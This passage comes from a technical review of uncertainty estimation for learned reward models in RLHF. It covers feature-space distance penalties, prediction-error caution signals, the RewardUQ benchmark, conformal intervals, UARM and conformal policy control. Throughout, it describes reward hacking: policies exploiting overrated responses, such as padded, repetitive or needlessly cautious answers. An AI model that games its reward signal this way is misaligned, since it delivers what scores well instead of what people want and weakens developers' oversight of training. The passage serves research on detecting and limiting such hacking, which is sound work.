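| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 15 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama3-8B | 5 | 26 | 46 | 6 |

On the harmlessness prompts, where the unpenalised policy still showed some reward hacking, both penalties helped, and the distance penalty was slightly better. On the helpfulness prompts, only the KL penalty hurt performance considerably. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that a KL penalty can exclude good policies, although its weight might have been too high for this reward.

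Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a warning signal. If the supervised model's responses are normally distributed in the compressed space, the squared distance has a chi-square distribution, and the share of policy responses beyond its 99th percentile should be about 1 per cent. With an ordinary reward model, that share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

### Prediction error as a caution signal

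*From Curiosity to Caution* measures unfamiliarity by how badly a second network predicts the reward model's features. The target $T(x,a)$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer of the frozen reward model. The researchers sample ordinary responses from the language model and train a smaller predictor $P$ to reproduce the target on them. Best-of-n sampling then keeps the response with the highest value of

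$$\hat r(x,a)-\lambda\,\|P(x,a)-T(x,a)\|^2,$$

after putting the reward and the error on a common scale. Training the predictor requires no human labels.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 candidates per question. The predictor trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

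| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The signal removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the gain there came from choosing typical responses, not from a better estimate of the reward. Some of the gain may be related to format. *From Curiosity to Caution* examines an example in which the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The signal moved it to 996th place.

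The choice of target also affects accuracy. At 512 candidates, accuracy was 81.0 per cent with the reward model's features but never exceeded 74.9 per cent with those of a random network.

The theoretical analysis assumes that the learned reward is exactly right in a few feature directions and wrong only in the others, where the predictor can detect the errors. Under further conditions, including normally distributed features, the cautious rule beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$. But if the correct and spurious parts of the reward are independent in this model, ordinary best-of-n never gets worse as $n$ grows. The model therefore explains the benefit of caution better than it explains the fall in GSM8K accuracy from 79 to 71 per cent.

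### When the features hide the difference

Every method in this section can detect only the differences between responses that its features preserve. Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons, the better answer exceeds the other by 1 in both length and helpfulness, and training merges these two properties into a single feature, their average. Let the feature's estimated weight be 1, every logistic weight be 1/4, and $\lambda=1$. Consider an answer that is longer than the reference by 3 but no more helpful.

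| Features | Estimated gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Length and helpfulness separate | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Merged into one | 1.5 | 0.29 |

If people care only about helpfulness, the true gain is zero. With separate features, zero is well inside the wide interval. With the merged feature, zero is more than five standard errors from the estimate, so the interval excludes the true value. More comparisons of the same kind would only narrow it further. The idle unit from the discussion of near-zero gradients also makes the standard error too small. Its feature for an untested casual response is 0.01, so the last-layer standard error is only 0.01.

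Freezing the features ignores uncertainty about which features the network should have learned. AdvPO's theorem includes a term for errors in the hidden layers, but only as a constant upper bound, which the method drops because a constant doesn't affect comparisons between responses. The actual error can still differ between responses. Zhang and colleagues defend frozen features by pointing out that pre-trained representations work well on many tasks. This argument suits a network that isn't fine-tuned on the comparisons, like the one Liu and colleagues use. AdvPO's reward models, however, adjust their features to fit the comparisons, and the method then uses the same comparisons to compute the width.

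A later test suggests that distance in an ordinary reward model's feature space is a poor guide to which responses are reward-hacked. Miao and colleagues plotted responses in that space and used GPT-4 to identify the hacked ones, such as repetitive or needlessly cautious answers. Outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, but they did in InfoRM's compressed space. This finding could still be consistent with AdvPO's results, because the average width may rise with over-optimisation even if it does not identify the bad responses. The evidence comes from visual inspection of a two-dimensional projection, and it concerns distance from the supervised model's responses rather than AdvPO's width.

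Compression discards whatever did not help predict past choices, so a new kind of bad response that differs only in the discarded details would look ordinary. The caution signal can also fail if the predictor is too accurate. The predictors that reproduced the features most accurately, with an error of 0.127, gave final accuracies of 78.4 and 80.2 per cent on GSM8K, while simpler ones with errors of 0.24 to 0.28 reached 81.3 to 82.2 per cent. The researchers attribute this to a strong predictor also reproducing the features of unfamiliar responses, so that its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

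Zhang and colleagues suggest adding features from intermediate layers, which may preserve distinctions that the last layer has lost. But a larger set of features would also capture more differences that people don't care about, so the method would penalise harmless novelty as well as errors.

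## Tests of whether the uncertainty estimates are calibrated

Ensembles and last-layer methods estimate an uncertainty width for each learned reward, and pessimism protects the policy only if that width is large enough. This is hard to check because nobody observes the true reward, and a single choice between two responses is compatible with any pair of rewards. Researchers therefore have to test the widths against a substitute for the true reward.

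### Substitutes for a reward nobody observes

A gold reward model gives a score, treated as the true reward, for any response, including the odd ones that an optimised policy produces. A researcher can then measure coverage probability by repeating the whole procedure on many fresh sets of comparisons, as Liu and colleagues did in simulations with three features. For a large network, this would mean training the reward model hundreds of times. A single run gives only the share of responses whose intervals contain their gold scores. That share can be 95 per cent even if the confidence set excludes the gold reward, because the set must cover the gold scores of all responses at once.

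The labels also have to be random draws from the Bradley-Terry model. If the response with the higher gold reward always wins, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the comparisons show the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their rewards, so the learned and gold rewards have no common scale. A good result with a gold model may not carry over to human judgement.

Asking many people about the same pair of responses gets closer to human judgement. If 70 out of 100 prefer one response, the preference probability is between about 0.60 and 0.79 with 95 per cent confidence, so the reward gap is between about 0.4 and 1.3. The researcher can compare this range with the model's interval. But each pair takes a hundred labels, and the gap remains uncertain when preferences are lopsided: a result of 98 out of 100 is compatible with a gap anywhere from about 2.6 to 6.

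Ordinary datasets contain one label per pair. Hahami and colleagues point out that preference probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 then produce the same label, which harms calibration. They recommend graded preferences and a training loss such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded preference. Their variance penalty depends heavily on calibration because an estimated standard deviation half the correct size gives a quarter of the correct penalty.

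The easiest test is to compare the model's predictions with held-out choices. Among pairs where the model gives one response a 70 per cent chance of winning, that response should win about 70 per cent of the time. However, a model can pass this test while giving the wrong probability for every pair. If half the pairs have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, a model that predicts 0.7 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, even though each prediction is off by 0.2.

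Researchers can also rank responses by estimated uncertainty and check whether errors are larger where the uncertainty is higher. This tests whether the widths help distinguish good predictions from bad ones, but not whether the widths are the right size, because dividing every width by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged.

### RewardUQ

*RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty estimates that researchers at ETH Zurich published in February 2026, uses held-out choices. Each method supplies a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for every response, which define the bounds

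$$\overline r(x,a)=r(x,a)+b\,u(x,a),\qquad \underline r(x,a)=r(x,a)-b\,u(x,a),$$

where $b$ is a fixed multiplier. The probability that people prefer $a^1$ to $a^2$ then lies between

$$\sigma\big(\underline r(x,a^1)-\overline r(x,a^2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\big(\overline r(x,a^1)-\underline r(x,a^2)\big).$$

Suppose two responses have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, and $b=2$. Their intervals run from 1.1 to 1.9 and from 0.1 to 0.9. The predicted probability that the first response is preferred is 0.73, with bounds of 0.55 and 0.86. The probability reaches these bounds only if both rewards are wrong by 0.4 in opposite directions, which is unlikely for two similar responses.

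The researchers compared four estimators.

| Estimator | Source of the uncertainty | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of output networks | Standard deviation across 20 small networks | The small networks, on frozen features |
| Ensemble of low-rank adapters | Standard deviation across 8 adapters | The adapters and their output layers |
| Dropout | Standard deviation across 20 random masks, each switching off part of the final features | A language model trained with DPO |
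| Bayesian last layer | Laplace approximation | The output weights, on frozen features |

They trained these on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The starting networks were general Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Because of the computation required, they tested the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters. They ran the final evaluation on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of comparisons in chat, safety and reasoning.

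To measure accuracy, they call a prediction confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap. Let $A$ be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, $T$ the share that it ranks correctly and confidently, and $F$ the share that it ranks wrongly but confidently. The ranking score is

$$\frac{T}{A+0.2(1-A)}-\frac{F}{(1-A)+0.2A}.$$

A high score can come from accuracy alone. A model with $A=0.8$, $T=0.5$ and $F=0.05$ scores 0.46, but a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and reports no uncertainty scores 0.62, because it makes every prediction confidently.

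Expected calibration error groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the gap between each group's predicted and observed win rates. A similar measure for lower bounds counts only violations, where a group's average lower bound exceeds the share of pairs that the response wins. It therefore does not penalize intervals that are too wide. It can also miss wrong bounds, because it averages over each group. For example, every pair in a group might have a lower bound of 0.6, while the true win probability is 0.4 for half the pairs and 0.9 for the rest. The response then wins 65 per cent of the time, so the measured error is zero although half the bounds are wrong.

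On RewardBench, the prediction error typically stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. For the general Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the bound error was below 0.01. A bound error of 0.04 is not impressive, because a model with zero-width intervals could achieve it. The researchers count every pair in both orders, so such a model's bound error is exactly half its prediction error, and a prediction error of 0.08 would give 0.04. The bound error of the ensemble of output networks rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter model.

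The Bayesian last layer had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of output networks did better after training on UltraFeedback. The starting network and its size mattered most. Both methods that use frozen features improved considerably when they started from a Skywork reward model, but did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from a general model. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They also describe the term that centres the rewards of ensemble members around zero as crucial, although their own search switched it off for three of the ten starting networks.

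The comparison is harder to interpret because the multiplier $b$ was 2 for the output networks and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer. The Bayesian last layer also omits the logistic weights from its information matrix. Those weights are at most 1/4, so omitting them at least halves the standard error in directions that many comparisons test. In those directions, the interval extends at most a quarter of a correctly computed standard error on either side, whereas a 95 per cent interval would extend about two standard errors. This estimator's good performance in the ranking is therefore not evidence that its intervals contain the true reward with any stated probability.

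### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version that needs only calibration examples the model did not train on.

Suppose a reward model predicts people's ratings of nine calibration responses, and its absolute errors, in order, are

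$$0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.8,\ 1.0,\ 1.5.$$

With nine calibration examples, the interval for 80 per cent coverage extends on each side by the eighth smallest error, because 0.8 times 10, the number of examples plus one, is 8. That error is 1.0, so if the model predicts 3.2 for a new response, the interval runs from 2.2 to 4.2. If the new response comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds for a bad model too, though its intervals are wide. For 95 per cent coverage, the method would need a tenth smallest error, but there are only nine, so the interval is infinite.

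The coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new responses. If one response in ten is long, intervals with 90 per cent coverage could contain the outcome for every short response and miss it for every long one. The method also requires an observed outcome for each calibration example, so it works with numerical ratings but cannot calibrate intervals for the unobserved reward in the Bradley-Terry model.

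### Conformal intervals in UARM

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from June 2026, applies this idea in a method called UARM. The reward network outputs a series of quantiles of a response's rating instead of a single number. For example, 11 quantiles divide the rating scale into 10 bins that should each contain the rating with a probability of 10 per cent. For each calibration response, the researchers take the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest run of two adjacent bins, and so on, and record how many bins they need to include the actual rating. If nine bins are enough for the required share of calibration responses, the interval for a new response is its narrowest run of nine bins. UARM uses the median as the reward.

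During reinforcement learning, UARM uses the interval widths to adjust GRPO, an algorithm that draws a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's mean $\mu$ from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. UARM converts each width into a noise variance $\nu_i^2$, subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to get $s^2$, and uses

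$$\tilde A_i=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\nu_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}.$$

The UARM paper gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip, whose mean reward is 9. A padded answer gets a reward of 20 and an advantage of 1.66, while a good answer gets a reward of 8 and an advantage of −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for the others, UARM's weighting reduces the padded answer's advantage to about 0.40 and changes the good answer's to −0.22. Training still moves the policy towards the padded answer, but more slowly, because the weighting never changes the sign of an advantage. A pessimistic rule would lower the padded answer's reward, and with enough uncertainty that reward would fall below the others.

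The conversion from width to noise also mistakenly divides the full width of the interval, rather than the half-width, by the normal quantile. Under the method's assumption of normal noise, this makes the noise variance four times too large.

A deeper problem is that the quantiles describe how much ratings vary, while pessimism needs the epistemic uncertainty about the average rating. If half of all raters give a response 2 and half give it 4, the interval stays wide even when there are enough ratings to know precisely that the average is 3.

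The experiments used the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, the overall scores in UltraFeedback and the severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF, and reserved 20 per cent of each training set for calibration. The baselines included dropout, several kinds of ensemble and other conformal methods. For each method, the table gives the mean squared error on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

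| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best baseline | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on every dataset, but by a small margin on the first two. The measure combines the quality of the predictions and the ranking, so a more accurate reward model could have a lower error even if its uncertainty estimates were no better.

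This measure also differs from coverage probability. If UARM's intervals were a hundred times narrower, the same responses would make up the least uncertain half and every number in the table would be unchanged, but the intervals would almost never contain the rating. Intervals of equal width for all responses can have exactly 90 per cent coverage and still be useless for ranking responses by uncertainty. The least uncertain half is also the wrong place to look for overrated responses, since pessimism matters most where uncertainty is high. The researchers report no coverage rates. They claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they test only offline prediction and leave wider tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

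### How training breaks the guarantee

The conformal argument requires the new response to come from the same distribution as the calibration responses, but training the policy changes that distribution. In the earlier three-response example, the original policy gives $z_1$ and $z_2$ 49 per cent of the time each and the overrated $z_3$ 2 per cent. Suppose the reward model's errors are 0.1 on $z_1$, 0.2 on $z_2$ and 1.0 on $z_3$. With 100 calibration responses in these proportions, the 95 per cent interval extends 0.2 on either side of the prediction. It contains the true reward for $z_1$ and $z_2$ but not for $z_3$, so its coverage is 98 per cent. If training then raises the probability of $z_3$ to 90 per cent, coverage falls to 10 per cent, although neither the reward model nor the intervals have changed.

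*C-GRPO* (2026) bounds this loss by the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, the distance is 0.88, exactly the loss of coverage. If no two responses tie, best-of-4 sampling has a distance of about 0.47 from its base policy, so a 90 per cent guarantee falls to 43 per cent. For best-of-64, the distance is about 0.92, so the guarantee falls to zero.

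Actual coverage can be much higher than the bound. The *C-GRPO* tests calibrated on school mathematics problems, and coverage stayed well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives a similar bound for robots and notes that new conditions do little harm if they leave the distribution of the robot's errors largely unchanged. A policy trained on a learned reward is a harder case, because training favours responses the reward model overrates.

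### Reweighting the calibration data

If the new policy is known, a weighted version of the method can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration example a weight $w_i$, the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. The new example has a weight $w_{\text{new}}$ too. The interval then uses a weighted quantile in which calibration error $i$ counts for

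$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j+w_{\text{new}}}$$

and the remaining share belongs to an infinite error, which stands for the unknown error of the new example. The relation between responses and ratings has to stay the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents such likelihood-ratio weights as a common strategy for several kinds of shift.

Tibshirani's group tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with 5,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90 per cent. Ordinary intervals had an average coverage of 90.2 per cent without a shift and 82.2 per cent with one. Weighting raised the second figure to 90.8 per cent with the true ratios and 91.0 per cent with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from split to split, however, because a few heavily weighted examples determined the result. A common formula for the effective number of examples is

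$$\hat n=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A developer can calculate the ratios exactly for a language model, but they are often very large. In the three-response example, if the new policy gives $z_1$ and $z_2$ 5 per cent each, the weight of $z_3$ is 45 and the others' weights are about 0.1, so 100 calibration responses have an effective sample size of only 2.5. When the new response is $z_3$, the infinite error carries 45/145, or 31 per cent, of the total weight. Because this exceeds 5 per cent, the 95 per cent interval is infinite. That interval fairly reflects what two ratings of $z_3$ can establish, but the only guidance it gives a policy is to avoid $z_3$.

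A 95 per cent interval is finite only if the number of calibration responses is at least about 19 times the new response's weight, which means 855 responses for $z_3$. If training has made a response 22,000 times as likely, as DPO did in an earlier example, about 420,000 ratings are needed. PET's unpenalised policy was 114 nats from its reference, so the correction would need far more ratings than anyone could collect.

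### When the intervals help to choose the policy

The weights also assume that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this standard case from feedback covariate shift, where the data already collected influence which examples come next. Pessimistic training creates such feedback if it uses calibrated intervals to choose a policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that conformal intervals can be valid for any policy fixed in advance, but that the guarantee no longer holds if the intervals are used to select the policy.

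Their solution is to calibrate the policy instead. A developer starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi_t$, and combines them as

$$\pi^{(c)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ c\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

A small cap $c$ gives the safe policy and a large one gives the optimised policy. The algorithm raises $c$ from its safest value and stops before the weighted estimate of the average loss, plus an allowance for the unseen example, exceeds the developer's tolerance. In the three-response example, suppose giving $z_3$ counts as a loss of 1 and the tolerance is 10 per cent. Without the allowance, the algorithm would stop at a cap of about 0.56, where the combined policy gives $z_3$ one time in ten.

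The theorem bounds the expected loss by the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap changes when one calibration example changes. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem that imitates biomolecular design. Without control, more than 80 per cent of the policy's proposals soon became infeasible. The method kept the share of infeasible proposals near the chosen limits, and a moderate limit slightly improved the best designs because fewer evaluations were wasted.

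This approach controls the loss without a confidence set for the reward, but it needs an initial policy that is already safe enough and a direct measurement of the loss on that policy's responses. Prinster's group acknowledge that the guarantee is still an average over prompts and calibration sets, and they consider it less informative about a particular action.

### The responses an optimiser selects

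Bounds with correct average coverage can fail for the selected response, even when the new responses are of the same kind as the old ones. Take 64 responses with equal true rewards and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting 1.64 standard deviations from each estimate gives a lower bound that is valid 95 per cent of the time, so the bounds would appear perfectly calibrated in a test on randomly chosen responses. Best-of-64 sampling picks the response with the largest error, and its bound is valid only if all 64 bounds are, which has probability $0.95^{64}$, or about 4 per cent. Selecting by the lower bound picks the same response, because every estimate is reduced by the same amount.

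A penalty of about 3.2 standard deviations is needed to restore 95 per cent validity for the selected response. With a thousand responses, the required penalty rises to 3.9 standard deviations. This is why the guarantees for a linear reward use a radius that covers every direction at once.

Errors in a real reward model are not independent, which can make selection much worse. Suppose intervals have 90 per cent coverage but miss the true reward for the 10 per cent of responses with the highest predicted rewards. Best-of-64 then selects one of these responses 99.9 per cent of the time.

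Pessimism needs a valid lower bound on the value of the policy that training chooses. Held-out comparisons cannot establish that the bound is valid, because the optimiser did not select the responses in them. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of policy training. Best-of-$n$ sampling would avoid most of those complications while still including selection. A researcher could keep the reward model and its intervals fixed, increase $n$, and check at each value how often the lower bound for the selected response exceeds its gold reward. Alternatively, they could collect enough new human comparisons to estimate the selected response's advantage over a reference response.
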